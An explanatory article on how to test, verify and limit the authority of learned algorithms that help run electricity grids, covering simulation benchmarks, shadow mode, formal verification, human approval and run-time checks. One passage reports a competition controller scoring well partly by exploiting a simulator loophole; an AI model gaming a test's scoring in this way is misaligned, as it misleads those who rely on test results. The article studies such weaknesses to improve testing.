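In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia led data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to drop off the grid. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many of the data centres had power supplies that counted such dips and switched to backup after three in a minute, then stayed there until staff reconnected them by hand. The line equipment and the power supplies each followed a sensible rule, but together those rules turned a single line fault into a large loss of demand.

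Losing demand leaves the grid with too much generation and lightly loaded lines, which raise the voltage. NERC has analysed numerous such losses in the eastern North American and Texas grids since 2022. Planning studies had not predicted them, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026).

NERC responded on 4 May with *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), only the third alert it has issued at its highest level. The alert covers "computational loads", which include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. NERC asks grid companies to take seven actions, which include collecting these sites' protection settings, simulating the loss of several sites at once and installing recorders that capture what happens during a fault. Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for declining to act.

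NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes load reductions and oscillations that happen within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". Operators could not have foreseen them from their screens, because the rules that triggered them were inside the customers' equipment. An algorithm trained only on control-room data would lack the same information. It might learn that demand sometimes disappears after a fault, but not that the third dip in a minute triggers the loss.

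Control algorithms can also disturb one another. Suppose the voltage at a substation is 4 kilovolts too high, and each controller corrects the whole error at each step. One controller fixes it in a single step. If two controllers measure at the same moment and neither accounts for the other, together they lower the voltage by 8 kilovolts and leave it 4 too low. At the next step they push it 4 too high again. With three controllers the error grows, from 4 too high to 8 too low to 16 too high.

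If m controllers each correct a fraction g of the error, then

next error = (1 − mg) × current error

and the swings die out only if mg is less than 2. Controllers that each correct 30% of the error would settle down in a group of six, but a seventh would make the swings grow. A vendor who tested one controller by itself would find nothing wrong.

Engineers avoid this with conventional controllers by making them respond at different speeds or putting one in charge of the rest. To do the same with a learned controller, they would have to measure how strongly it responds in many conditions, and repeat the measurements after every update.

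### The same flaw in many places

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Its software supplied 20 pieces of data, but the update made it look for a 21st, so it read memory that it should not have and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

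When a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers in July 2024, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, even though the electricity supply was normal. Microsoft estimated that the update affected less than 1% of all Windows computers, so the number of copies of a product is a poor measure of how much depends on them.

This was a common-mode failure, the simultaneous failure of several systems that share a component, a supplier or a flaw. It can undo most of the benefit of a backup, much as a shortage of fuel does for a hospital with two generators. Suppose a control room has a main forecasting system and a backup, and each is out of action in a fraction q = 0.001 of all hours. If their failures are independent, both are down for one hour in a million, or about one hour in 114 years. Now suppose that a fraction β = 0.1 of each system's failures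 comes from a cause that affects both. The chance that both are down in a given hour becomes

βq + [(1 − β)q]² ≈ 0.0001

or about one hour every 14 months, almost all of it from the shared cause.

Buying the backup from a second vendor removes some shared causes of failure but leaves others. Two products may use the same weather forecast, run in the same cloud or be built on the same language model. In Ohio in 2003, the backup server took over the stalled alarm program from the main server.

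Sharing a product can also make neighbouring grids less able to help each other. Suppose ten control rooms each have a demand forecast that is typically wrong by 300 megawatts. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is typically about 950 megawatts (300 × √10). If all ten use the same model and it underestimates demand by 300 megawatts in every area during a cold spell, their combined shortfall is 3,000 megawatts, and none has power to spare for the others.

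Companies can limit the harm from a bad update by installing it in one control room first and waiting before installing it in others. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that later crashed, it could have stopped at about 85,000 crashes. Staggered installation works less well for a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, because every control room may have installed the new version long before the first severe storm exposes it. Protecting against that kind of flaw requires some control rooms to keep using a different method, even if it is slightly less accurate on ordinary days.

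## Testing the algorithm before it acts on the grid

A flaw that appears only in a severe storm is much cheaper to find before any control room has installed the algorithm. Engineers can look for such flaws in five ways: replaying past events, simulating the grid, deliberately searching for bad cases, testing with real control hardware, and finally running the algorithm in shadow mode, where its decisions on live data are recorded but not carried out. The early tests are quick and cheap, so they can weed out poor algorithms before anyone spends a year on shadow mode.

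Testers first have to write down the conditions in which the algorithm is supposed to work. Al-Refai and colleagues call these conditions the operational design domain, a term from the car-safety standard ISO 21448. For a model that recommends how to relieve overloaded lines, the domain might be demand between 60% and 100% of the usual peak, with at most two lines out of service. Without such a definition, a vendor can dismiss any failure by saying the algorithm wasn't meant to handle that case.

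### Replaying past events

In a replay, engineers feed archived measurements to the algorithm in the order they arrived and compare its output with what happened. This is a good test of a forecast, because the archive contains the true demand. Passing shows that the algorithm can cope with real meters, including faulty ones, provided the archive holds the raw readings. If staff have since corrected the data, the replay will be easier than the real day was. On 14 August 2003, for example, MISO's engineers were working with the wrong status for two lines, and a corrected archive would show the right status.

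Replay is a much weaker test of actions. If the algorithm would have opened a line at 14:05 and the operators did not, every later reading comes from a grid with that line still in service, so the replay can test the first decision but not its consequences. How often the algorithm agrees with the operators is only modest evidence of its quality, since they may have made a mistake or had several good options.

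Replay results can also greatly overstate how well a model will perform. Snapshots taken five minutes apart are almost identical. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of them to training and the rest to testing, a test snapshot has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. The model can then score well by reproducing what it learned from that neighbour. Testers can check for this by keeping whole storms, or a whole later year, out of the training data and seeing whether the score drops.

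### Learning agents in simulated grids

A simulator can calculate the effects of actions that nobody took on the real grid. The best-known tests of this kind are the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, which researchers from the French transmission operator RTE and other organisations began in 2019. Every five minutes of simulated time, an agent (here, any program that chooses actions) receives the power flow on each line. It can connect or disconnect lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change the output of generators. The simulator then solves the circuit equations and disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long. The run ends if customers lose power.

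The first competition used a grid of 14 substations and 20 lines, and its organisers judged the entries on ten secret scenarios, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the much harder 2020 edition, which had two contests, each with 24 secret test weeks. One contest had a simulated opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, and the other varied the share of renewable energy. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that did nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 if it also reduced operating costs.

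A team from Baidu won both contests, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. The organisers' rule-based program scored about 25 in the first. The runner-up in the second used no machine learning. It tried 200 selected actions in the simulator, chose among them, and finished within two points of Baidu. The ten best teams in each contest all checked their actions in the simulator before taking them.

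Of the 24 weeks with the opponent, there were nine that no agent completed, nearly all in winter, when demand was high. In the other contest, there were seven such weeks, all with about 27% or 32% renewable energy. The training data covered shares from 10% to 30%, so distribution shift could explain the failures at 32% but not those at 27%.

Those results are six years old, and the problem is now close to solved on the smallest grid. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained agents that search through sequences of possible actions, much as the AlphaZero program does in chess. On the 14-substation grid, their best design survived an average of 98.43% of a four-week run, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. A simpler learning agent did far worse than doing nothing, surviving only 1.1%.

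The 98.43% is an average of the peaks of four training runs, whereas a control room has to choose one version without knowing which will do best. It also measures time survived, not test runs completed. An agent that completes 97 test runs out of 100 and collapses halfway through the other three has survived 98.5% of the time, despite three blackouts. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) reports both measures, but it averages the results for one design over only the three training runs out of five that succeeded. A company that trained this design once might get one of the failures.

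Success on a small grid has not carried over easily to larger ones. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of standard tasks developed with grid operators. The best of the common learning methods tested kept the 14-substation grid running for 99% of a month. On the grids with 36 and 118 substations, none averaged more than 29%. A single substation in the larger grids can have more than 65,000 possible arrangements, and each method had at most 48 hours to train, so these scores are a baseline for researchers and don't show the most that learning can achieve.

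The latest competition, in 2026, used the grid of 118 substations. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe a controller that completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test. It generates candidate actions with conventional calculations, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. It has no learned decision rule. The team tried adding learned components to propose actions, rank them or choose them outright. The first two brought no detectable improvement, and the third performed worse after training than before. The team cautions that these results apply to the models it tried, not to learning in general.

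With 19 failures in 208 weeks, the true failure rate is probably between 6% and 14% a week. That rate would be intolerable on a real grid, but the test was deliberately harsh, with attacks scheduled about every 32 hours in each of three regions.

Part of the controller's success also came from a loophole. The simulated opponent cancels an attack on a region if any of the lines it can attack there is already out of service. The controller therefore deliberately keeps one such line open in each region. The team measured the effect on 764 practice weeks:

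| Controller | Weeks completed | Attacks that took place |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| Same controller without deliberately opening lines | 679 | 2,378 |
| Doing nothing | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 | 3,513 |

Lightning can strike a region where a line is already open, and the power then has one fewer path if another line trips. The last row is a clear sign of a weak test. Reconnecting a line after a fault is ordinary good practice, but the controller that did only this completed fewer weeks than the one that did nothing, because each reconnection allowed the opponent to attack again. Testers should suspect the simulator when a sensible action scores worse than no action.

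Small samples also caused trouble. When the team compared two choices of lines to keep open on ten scenarios, the alternative led by 16.5 points, but in the same kind of comparison in the final phase, it trailed by 4.2 points. The practice software also differed from the competition platform. On the platform, the controller kept using the grid's original layout to calculate how flows would shift, even after lines had opened. It still did well, probably because it checked its candidate actions in a full simulation.

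Simulated grids also omit much of the complexity of real ones. The standard ones have between five and 118 substations, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), while a national transmission grid can have thousands of connection points. Marchesini and colleagues add that the simulations use synthetic demand and generation data, and random disconnections instead of a full N-1 analysis. Control of a real grid is often divided among several centres, which researchers have only begun to simulate in benchmarks such as *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026).

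Changes in the grid's layout are a particular difficulty. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes a neural network that calculates grid flows. Even with up to 20 components out of service, its results were about three times closer to satisfying the circuit equations than those of a common simplified method. But that figure is a median, so it doesn't show how the network performs in the worst cases, and the laboratory considers it an open problem to handle grids that the network has never encountered.

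### Searching for cases that break the algorithm

Random simulation is a poor way to find rare failures. A grid with 186 lines has 17,205 pairs of lines that could fail together. If the algorithm mishandles only five of those pairs, a test of 1,000 random pairs has about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Testers also have to simulate the pairs at different levels of demand, since losing two lines that is harmless in spring may be dangerous on a winter evening.

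A deliberate search starts from a case that the algorithm only just handles and makes it slightly harder. For a neural network, the mathematics of training can show which way to go. Let x be the list of inputs, such as the demand at each substation, and v(x) the size of the worst overload that results from the network's answer. The search repeats the step

x → x + η · sign(∂v/∂x)

where η is a small step size and ∂v/∂x shows how the overload changes with each input. If demand at one substation makes the overload worse, the search raises it a little. If demand at another relieves the overload, the search lowers it. After each step, the program pulls any input that has left the permitted range back to the edge. A few hundred steps may uncover a failure that millions of random cases would miss.

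The developers can then train the algorithm on the failures. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) describes adding each counterexample and several similar cases to the training data of a neural network that assesses stability, then validating the result on a separate set of grid layouts. The separate set is essential because an algorithm that passes a test it has trained on may still fail on other cases.

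A search for failures may find nothing because the search is bad, not because the algorithm is good. Testers can check the search by planting a fault, such as a winter limit on a line that should have a summer one, and seeing whether the search finds it. Even a good search doesn't show how often failures will occur, and forty failures that require an impossible combination of demands matter less than one that occurs every January. Security testing is a separate job because attackers can run such searches too.

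### Tests with real control hardware

In most simulations, a command takes effect at once, but a real command passes through servers, communications links and substation equipment, any of which may be slow or broken. To test the whole chain, engineers connect actual relays and control equipment to a grid simulation running in real time. The equipment receives the simulated voltages and currents, and its commands go back into the simulation.

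A correct decision can be useless if it takes effect too late. Suppose an overloaded line will trip after 90 seconds. The readings are 4 seconds old when they reach the control room, the state estimator takes 25 seconds, the algorithm 10, the operator's approval 45 and the switching 15. The switching finishes after 99 seconds, when the line has already tripped. In a simulation with no delays, the same algorithm would have prevented the trip.

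The algorithm may not be the slow part. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. When developers measure decision time, they should include the time spent checking candidate actions, as *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) does.

Hardware tests also let engineers cause faults deliberately, such as by cutting a communications link, delivering readings late or restarting a server in the middle of a disturbance. Engineers can freeze a program and force a switch to the backup to look for the kind of fault that silenced the Ohio control room's alarms in 2003. A hardware test in which every message arrives complete and on time is probably not demanding enough.

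These tests are slow because the hardware can't run faster than real time. Running all 208 weeks of the 2026 competition would take four years, so engineers have to choose a few cases. The worst results of the deliberate search are a good place to start. The grid is still simulated, so testing with the relays and servers won't reveal a wrong line limit in the grid model.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the algorithm receives the same live data as the operators and records what it would do, but doesn't act, so there is no risk to customers. This tests it on the odd readings and unplanned repairs of a real grid. Engineers can then simulate both the algorithm's action and the operators' from the same grid conditions and compare the results. The most useful cases to review are those where the algorithm and the operators disagree, especially if the reviewers don't know which action came from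 the algorithm.

Agreement rates can be misleading. If the right decision is to do nothing 98% of the time, a program that always recommends doing nothing will agree with perfect operators 98% of the time. At one decision every five minutes, there are 105,120 decisions in a year, and only about 2,100 of them would require action. Testers should report results for those separately.

Operators on shift should not see the algorithm's output during this test. If they do, they may follow it, which would raise the agreement rate even when the algorithm is wrong. Separate trials should test whether operators notice its errors.

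Even a long period in shadow mode can't show how the algorithm handles the consequences of its own decisions. For example, a voltage controller might use up the reserves needed for the next fault over several hours. In shadow mode, operators keep restoring those reserves, so the controller might not be tested with depleted reserves until it is actively controlling the grid.

### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

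If an algorithm fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers therefore need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If there is one failure, they need about 47,000 in total. If they fix the fault, the count restarts at zero, because the corrected algorithm is a different one.

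At one decision every five minutes, 30,000 trials take 104 days. A full year without failure would put the failure rate below 1 in 35,000 only if the decisions were independent, and they aren't. A cold spell lasts for days, and a model that is wrong about one may be wrong hundreds of times in a row.

Counting failure episodes is safer than counting individual decisions. However finely the testers divide the year, a clean record rules out only rates above about three episodes a year. If each episode lasted two days, or 576 decisions, three would include 1,728 wrong decisions. That is about 1 in 61 of the year's decisions, a far higher rate than 1 in 35,000.

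Blackouts are too rare for one control room to test the algorithm by experience alone. In the earlier break-even example, one additional blackout in 500 years cancelled the algorithm's whole saving. Showing that the algorithm stays below that rate would take 1,500 years of operation without a failure. A hundred control rooms could in principle collect that much experience in 15 years, but only if they all kept the same version and their failures were independent. Independent failures are unlikely when the rooms share the same software.

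Emergencies are the hardest case to test because they are rare. If a control room has four in a year and the algorithm would have handled all of them well, its failure rate in emergencies could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. (With so few trials, 3/n is too rough, and the exact formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).) Simulation can add to the count, but a random sample of simulated decisions would include few emergencies. If emergencies make up 0.1% of all decisions, a sample of 30,000 includes about 30 of them, and handling all 30 well would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. If testers instead simulated 30,000 emergencies and the algorithm handled them all well, that would put its failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for that mix of emergencies. Engineers would still have to judge how well the mix resembles real emergencies on the grid.

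### Proving what a neural network will do

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tested, so it does not rely on counting trials.

A very small network shows how this works. Suppose it decides how many megawatts to send down a line with a limit of 200 when demand is a fraction d of its peak:

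flow = 150 + 90 · max(0, d − 0.5) + 40 · max(0, 0.9 − d)

Each "max" is one artificial neuron. The engineer wants to prove that the flow stays within the limit for every d from 0.6 to 1.0. In that range, the first neuron's output is at most 0.5 and the second's is at most 0.3, so the flow is at most 150 + 45 + 12 = 207 megawatts. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the flow stays within the limit.

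The two neurons can't reach their maximums together, because the first peaks at high demand and the second at low demand. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.9. Below that point, the flow is at most 150 + 36 + 12 = 198. Above it, the second neuron is at zero and the flow is at most 195. Both bounds are under 200, so the proof is complete.

Real verification tools use tighter bounds than these, but they split the problem in the same way. In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the number of pieces, so a tool may run out of time before it can prove or disprove that the limit holds.

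In general, let X be the range of inputs, f(x) the network's answer, c the quantity of interest, such as the flow on a line, and c_max its limit. The worst violation is

ν* = max over all x in X of max(0, c(f(x)) − c_max)

If ν* is zero, the network never breaks the limit within X. A tool that can't find ν* exactly may still prove an upper bound, U. ν* then lies between the largest violation found in tests and U.

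The calculation is harder for a realistic grid model because its equations multiply voltages by each other. In the simplified "DC" model of power flow, only the neurons are nonlinear. The full alternating-current equations add quadratic terms, as Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis explain in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022).

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) applied verification with the full AC power-flow equations to grid models with 57 to 793 buses, or connection points. They trained networks to find the cheapest safe dispatch when each load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The networks had three hidden layers with at most 250 neurons each, making them far smaller than a language model. They trained some versions with a penalty for the worst violation that a fast verification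 method could not rule out.

These are the results for the largest grid, from a network that predicts the voltage at every bus. The units are "per unit", in which 1 is the normal voltage or, by custom, 100 megawatts:

| Violation of limits | Ordinary training | Training with the worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Generator output: largest in 5,000 tests | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Generator output: guaranteed bound | 3,820 | 4.66 |
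| Voltage: largest in 5,000 tests | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Voltage: guaranteed bound | 53 | 0.35 |

The two networks gave similar results in the 5,000 tests, but their guarantees differ enormously. The bound of 3,820 means only that the tool could not rule out, in the five minutes it had, that the network would order 382,000 megawatts from a generator. Training with the penalty produced a network that is much easier to analyse.

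But 0.35 is still far too much, because it means voltage could be outside its limits by 35% of the normal value. Spain's grid collapsed in 2025 after voltage rose more than 10% above normal. Giraud and colleagues point out that ordinary software can lower a generator setting that is too high, but can't correct voltages and line flows this way because they follow from the physics. The smallest grid, with 57 buses, was the only one for which they proved that there were no line-flow violations.

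The proof covers only the flows implied by the voltages the network predicts, and those voltages don't exactly match the real demand. On the largest grid, the penalised network matched total demand to within about 1%, but was off by about 15% on average at individual loads. The actual flows could therefore exceed a limit even when the predicted flows stay within it.

A second design avoids this by predicting only the generator settings and using a conventional power-flow program to calculate the rest. But the verification tool can't analyze that program, so the proof covers the generator settings and not the lines. On the 118-bus grid, the proof showed that the generators' voltage settings would always stay within their limits.

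Verification tools are improving partly through an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, the family of methods Giraud and colleagues used, took first place in July 2026. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which rewards caution.

One set of problems in the competition concerns optimal power flow. Each problem starts with a demand pattern that has a known safe dispatch. The task is to determine whether the network's violations of power balance, line limits, generator limits or voltage limits stay below a threshold when demand varies slightly from that pattern. The designers adjust the ranges and thresholds until a simple search of the kind described above no longer easily finds a violation. A proof for one of these problems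 covers only small changes around one demand pattern, so it is much weaker than a proof for every load between 60% and 100%.

The competition has also had to deal with rounding. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and two programs can round differently. A tool may therefore report a violation that falls just short of the threshold when the organisers rerun the network. Under the 2026 rules, a near miss of up to 0.0001 earns full points but can't be used to overturn another tool's proof. A grid engineer who needs a flow below 200 megawatts can allow for rounding by asking for a proof that it stays below 199.

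The same mathematics can be applied to conventional software. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) adapts neural-network verification to put guaranteed bounds on the dispatch calculation, including its security limits, in the simplified DC model.

### A correct proof with the wrong data

All of these proofs concern the network's numerical inputs and the equations that model the grid. In the earlier example of three parallel lines, line 2's limit had dropped to 110 megawatts on a hot afternoon, but the software still used the winter limit of 150. A verifier could correctly prove that the network never puts more than 150 megawatts on line 2, and the network could still recommend the switching that put 120 megawatts on the line and overloaded it.

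A faulty meter causes a similar problem. If demand is 105 megawatts and the meter shows 90, the proof guarantees a safe answer for a town that uses 90. Engineers can allow for small errors by asking for a stronger proof, in which the network receives x + e but the limits apply to the true state x:

c(f(x + e), x) ≤ c_max for all x in X and all errors |e| ≤ ε

This covers any meter that is wrong by no more than ε, but not one that shows three times the true value. If the engineers raise ε far enough to include that case, there may be no network that passes.

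A change in the grid's layout can also invalidate a proof. Giraud and colleagues' networks take only the loads as inputs, and the equations assume a fixed set of lines. When a line trips, the power takes other paths and the guarantee no longer applies. On a grid with 186 lines, engineers would need 187 proofs to cover the intact grid and the loss of any one line, and another 17,205 to cover the loss of any two.

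The control room therefore needs an independent way to check whether today's grid matches the one assumed in the proof. A few lines of ordinary code can check that every load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value and that every line is in service. Detecting a wrong line limit is much harder because the grid model itself contains the error, so someone may have to go out and measure how far the wires are sagging.

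## Deciding how much authority the algorithm gets

No test or proof can rule out every wrong answer, but a control room can limit the harm by restricting what the algorithm may do on its own. It makes sense to set the algorithm's authority separately for each task, even if the same neural network handles several, because operators might have hours to notice a bad demand forecast but only seconds to notice a bad command to open a circuit breaker.

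### From information to active control

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT described ten levels for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Five are enough for a control room:

| Kind of use | Level | What the algorithm does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Information | Forecasts, summarises or ranks | Works out what to do |
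| Advisory | Recommendation | Suggests one or more actions | Chooses an action and carries it out |
| Shared work | Action after approval | Prepares commands and sends them once someone approves | Approves or rejects each one |
| Active control | Action unless stopped | Announces an action and carries it out after a set delay | Can veto it during the delay |
| Active control | Action within limits | Acts without asking, inside fixed limits | Sets the limits, watches the results and can switch it off |

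Under "action unless stopped", an operator's silence counts as approval. An operator who spends two minutes on the phone to a power station has in effect approved every action the algorithm proposed in that time.

An algorithm can also have more authority than its label suggests. If a company calls a forecast advisory but feeds it into dispatch software that sends generators new targets every five minutes, the forecast affects equipment before anyone reviews it. An engineer can determine the algorithm's actual authority by tracing its output to the first person who could stop it and checking how long that person would have to act.

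### Time, reversibility, exposure and evidence

Human approval has a cost, because the grid may get worse while the algorithm waits. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the cost of carrying out a wrong one, q the share of wrong proposals that the person catches, and D the expected cost of the delay. Ignoring good proposals that the person rejects by mistake, approval is worthwhile when

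q · p · L > D

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one causes a local outage costing $50 million, and the operator catches half of the wrong ones. Requiring the operator's approval then avoids an average of $25,000 in losses per proposal. If a line will stay within its limits for another ten minutes, a two-minute delay adds almost no risk, so the algorithm should wait for approval. The share of errors the operator catches is the least certain of these numbers because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated proposals too readily.

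Suppose the algorithm predicts that a voltage collapse will black out a region in five seconds. If it is right, waiting two minutes for an operator's approval would cost $5 billion, so requiring approval makes no sense. However, a relay might do the job as well as a learned algorithm.

Whether an action is reversible depends on whether its consequences can be undone, as well as the switching itself. In August 2019 British customers had grid power back within 45 minutes, but train delays continued into Sunday. The number of customers exposed is easier to control, since a company can cap how many megawatts the algorithm may affect in one action. The cap should also reflect which customers the feeders supply, because the loss of Heathrow's supply in 2025 involved very few megawatts.

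The less time there is to respond to an emergency, the stronger the case for letting a machine act. But the fastest emergencies are often the rarest, so there is the least test evidence that a learned algorithm will handle them correctly.

| Task | Time available | Can people undo an error? | Customers exposed | Evidence a company can gather | Reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecast | Hours | Yes, until it is too late to start another power station | Few at first, but a whole region if reserves run out | Strong for ordinary days, weak for extreme weather | Information, issued without approval |
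| Alarm summary | Seconds to minutes | Yes, if the full alarm list stays on the screen | Up to the whole control area, if it hides a serious alarm | Moderate, from replays of past disturbances | Information, with no power to suppress alarms |
| Switching order | Minutes to days | Often, but not if it injures a crew or starts a cascade | From one feeder to a region | Moderate, because software can simulate every step | Draft that must pass a run-time check and get a person's approval |
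| Emergency load shedding | Under a second to several minutes | Power can return quickly, but some harm is permanent | Thousands to more than a million | Weak, because real cases are so rare | Fixed relays for the fastest cases, recommendation for slower ones |

The load-forecasting model gets the most authority, although a bad forecast can contribute to a regional shortage. Operators hold reserves against forecast errors, but these protect the grid only if someone sets their size independently of the forecasting model. If the company lets the model shrink the reserves whenever its confidence is high, a single mistake can both cause a shortage and leave too little in reserve to cover it.

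The main danger of an alarm summary is that it may leave out alarms. The display can help by showing how many alarms have arrived and how many the summary covers. If 400 have arrived and the summary covers 380, the operator knows to look for the other 20. An alarm count that stays at zero during a storm would also be suspicious.

How load shedding is controlled should depend on how much time there is to act. When frequency is collapsing, relays with fixed settings should act. When the operator has several minutes, an algorithm can recommend how much load to disconnect and from which feeders, and the operator can give the order.

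### What nine security agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, advised companies to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) when there is no "human in the loop". OT means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies cited safety and latency (the delay before a system responds) as their reasons. They also warned that when AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

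The agencies advise limiting AI's control over equipment rather than banning it. Where AI changes how equipment operates, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points at which a person can intervene. They also want each AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

The agencies are stricter about language models, which they think "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. They see these models as typically used in business systems, perhaps on data the company has exported from the control network. Predictive machine learning is more common close to the equipment, and they note that some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing.

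The latency argument is weaker than the safety one. A model that responds too slowly is a poor choice for fast control, but adding a person makes the response even slower. For functions that must finish within a second, the practical alternative to AI is a conventional automatic device.

CISA and its partners wrote their guidance for every kind of critical infrastructure, so they don't specify how many megawatts an algorithm may move or how many minutes an operator needs. The guidance is voluntary, but it gives considerable support to a control-room manager who refuses a vendor's request for active control.

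### Why relays may act alone

Protection relays already disconnect lines and customers without human approval, so that approval isn't essential. Engineers accept relays because they can predict and test what the relays will do.

A common type of relay trips sooner when the current is higher. Under one international standard, the delay in seconds is

t = T × 0.14 / [(I/Iₛ)^0.02 − 1]

where I is the current, Iₛ the current at which the relay starts to respond and T a setting that an engineer chooses. If Iₛ is 400 amperes and T is 0.2, the relay trips after 0.86 seconds at 2,000 amperes and after 0.59 seconds at 4,000. A technician can feed both currents into the relay and time it. Because the delay always falls as the current rises, any current between the two should produce a delay between 0.86 and 0.59 seconds.

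A neural network that passes tests at 2,000 and 4,000 amperes could still behave strangely at 3,000, and only a proof covering the whole range would rule that out.

Relay settings can be wrong, however. A distance relay estimates how far away a short circuit is by dividing voltage by current:

Z = V / I

A distance relay measures impedance (Z), which is low when there is a short circuit nearby, but also when the load is heavy and the voltage is sagging. Late in the afternoon of 14 August 2003, heavy load and sagging voltage caused a relay in Ohio to trip a major line, and the uncontrolled cascade began. The relay had worked as set, although there was no short circuit on the line.

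Engineers could trace the trip to one setting and write a rule against it. Relays on important North American lines must now generally tolerate 150% of the line's rating when the voltage is 85% of normal. Nobody can write such a simple rule for a neural network's internal workings, though a company can impose one on its outputs.

As a compromise, engineers can test several complete groups of relay settings, perhaps one for summer, one for winter and one for days with little conventional generation, and let a learned algorithm choose among them. The algorithm could still choose the wrong group, but it could not apply settings that nobody has tested.

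### Checking each action before it happens

A run-time check is an independent test that each proposed action must pass before any equipment moves. Suppose a city imports 300 megawatts over four identical lines, each limited to 120 megawatts, and a local power station supplies the rest of its demand. The algorithm proposes cutting the local station's output by 90 megawatts and importing cheaper power instead.

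The proposal goes to conventional power-flow software, which a different team wrote and maintains. The software calculates the flows after the change and tests them against the N-1 rule. The company has also set a fixed limit of 50 megawatts on any one action. The proposal fails two of the tests, so the algorithm tries a smaller one:

| Test | Lower local output by 90 MW | Lower local output by 50 MW |
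|---|---|---|
| Imports after the change | 390 MW | 350 MW |
| Flow on each line (limit 120 MW) | 97.5 MW, pass | 87.5 MW, pass |
| Flow on each remaining line if one fails (limit 120 MW) | 130 MW, fail | 116.7 MW, pass |
| Size of the action (limit 50 MW) | 90 MW, fail | 50 MW, pass |

The operator then sees the smaller change, the failure that would strain the grid most, and the 3.3-megawatt margin that would remain on each line. An operator who knows a thunderstorm is approaching might reasonably refuse. If the operator approves, the software repeats the tests just before sending the command, because the grid may have changed.

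The system logs the proposal, the test results, the approval and the command. In its guidance, CISA asks companies to log an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise an investigator might not be able to tell whether the operator or the algorithm changed a generator's output. The log should also include rejected proposals, because they show what the algorithm would have done unsupervised.

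An adequate check has to cover voltage as well as line flows, because Spain's grid passed its N-1 calculations on the morning of the 2025 blackout. It also has to test the grid after every step of a switching order, since a 12-step sequence can begin and end safely but still overload a line after step seven.

Even a perfect check tests only what the algorithm proposes. If the algorithm fails to detect an emergency and proposes nothing, the check has nothing to reject. Ordinary alarms and contingency analysis therefore have to keep running alongside the algorithm.

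### When the check uses the same bad data

Now suppose line 4 tripped an hour ago, but the control room's software still shows it in service. The algorithm and the check both take their list of available lines from that software. The check calculates that each of the four lines would carry 87.5 megawatts, and that if one failed, the other three would carry 116.7 each, so it approves the change.

In reality, three lines are carrying 116.7 megawatts each before anything else has failed. If one of them trips, the other two must carry 175 each, far above their limit of 120. The check applied the equations correctly to an incorrect picture of the grid, and the operator who approved the change saw the same picture.

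Comparing the software's model with the meters could have exposed the error. Before the change, the model put 75 megawatts on each of the four lines, but meters on the three working lines would have shown about 100. A run-time check should therefore first calculate the present flows from its model, and block any action if they differ from the measurements by more than the meters' usual error. This comparison can't catch a wrong line limit, because limits don't affect the flows, so the check also needs a separate source for limits, such as the line owner's current ratings.

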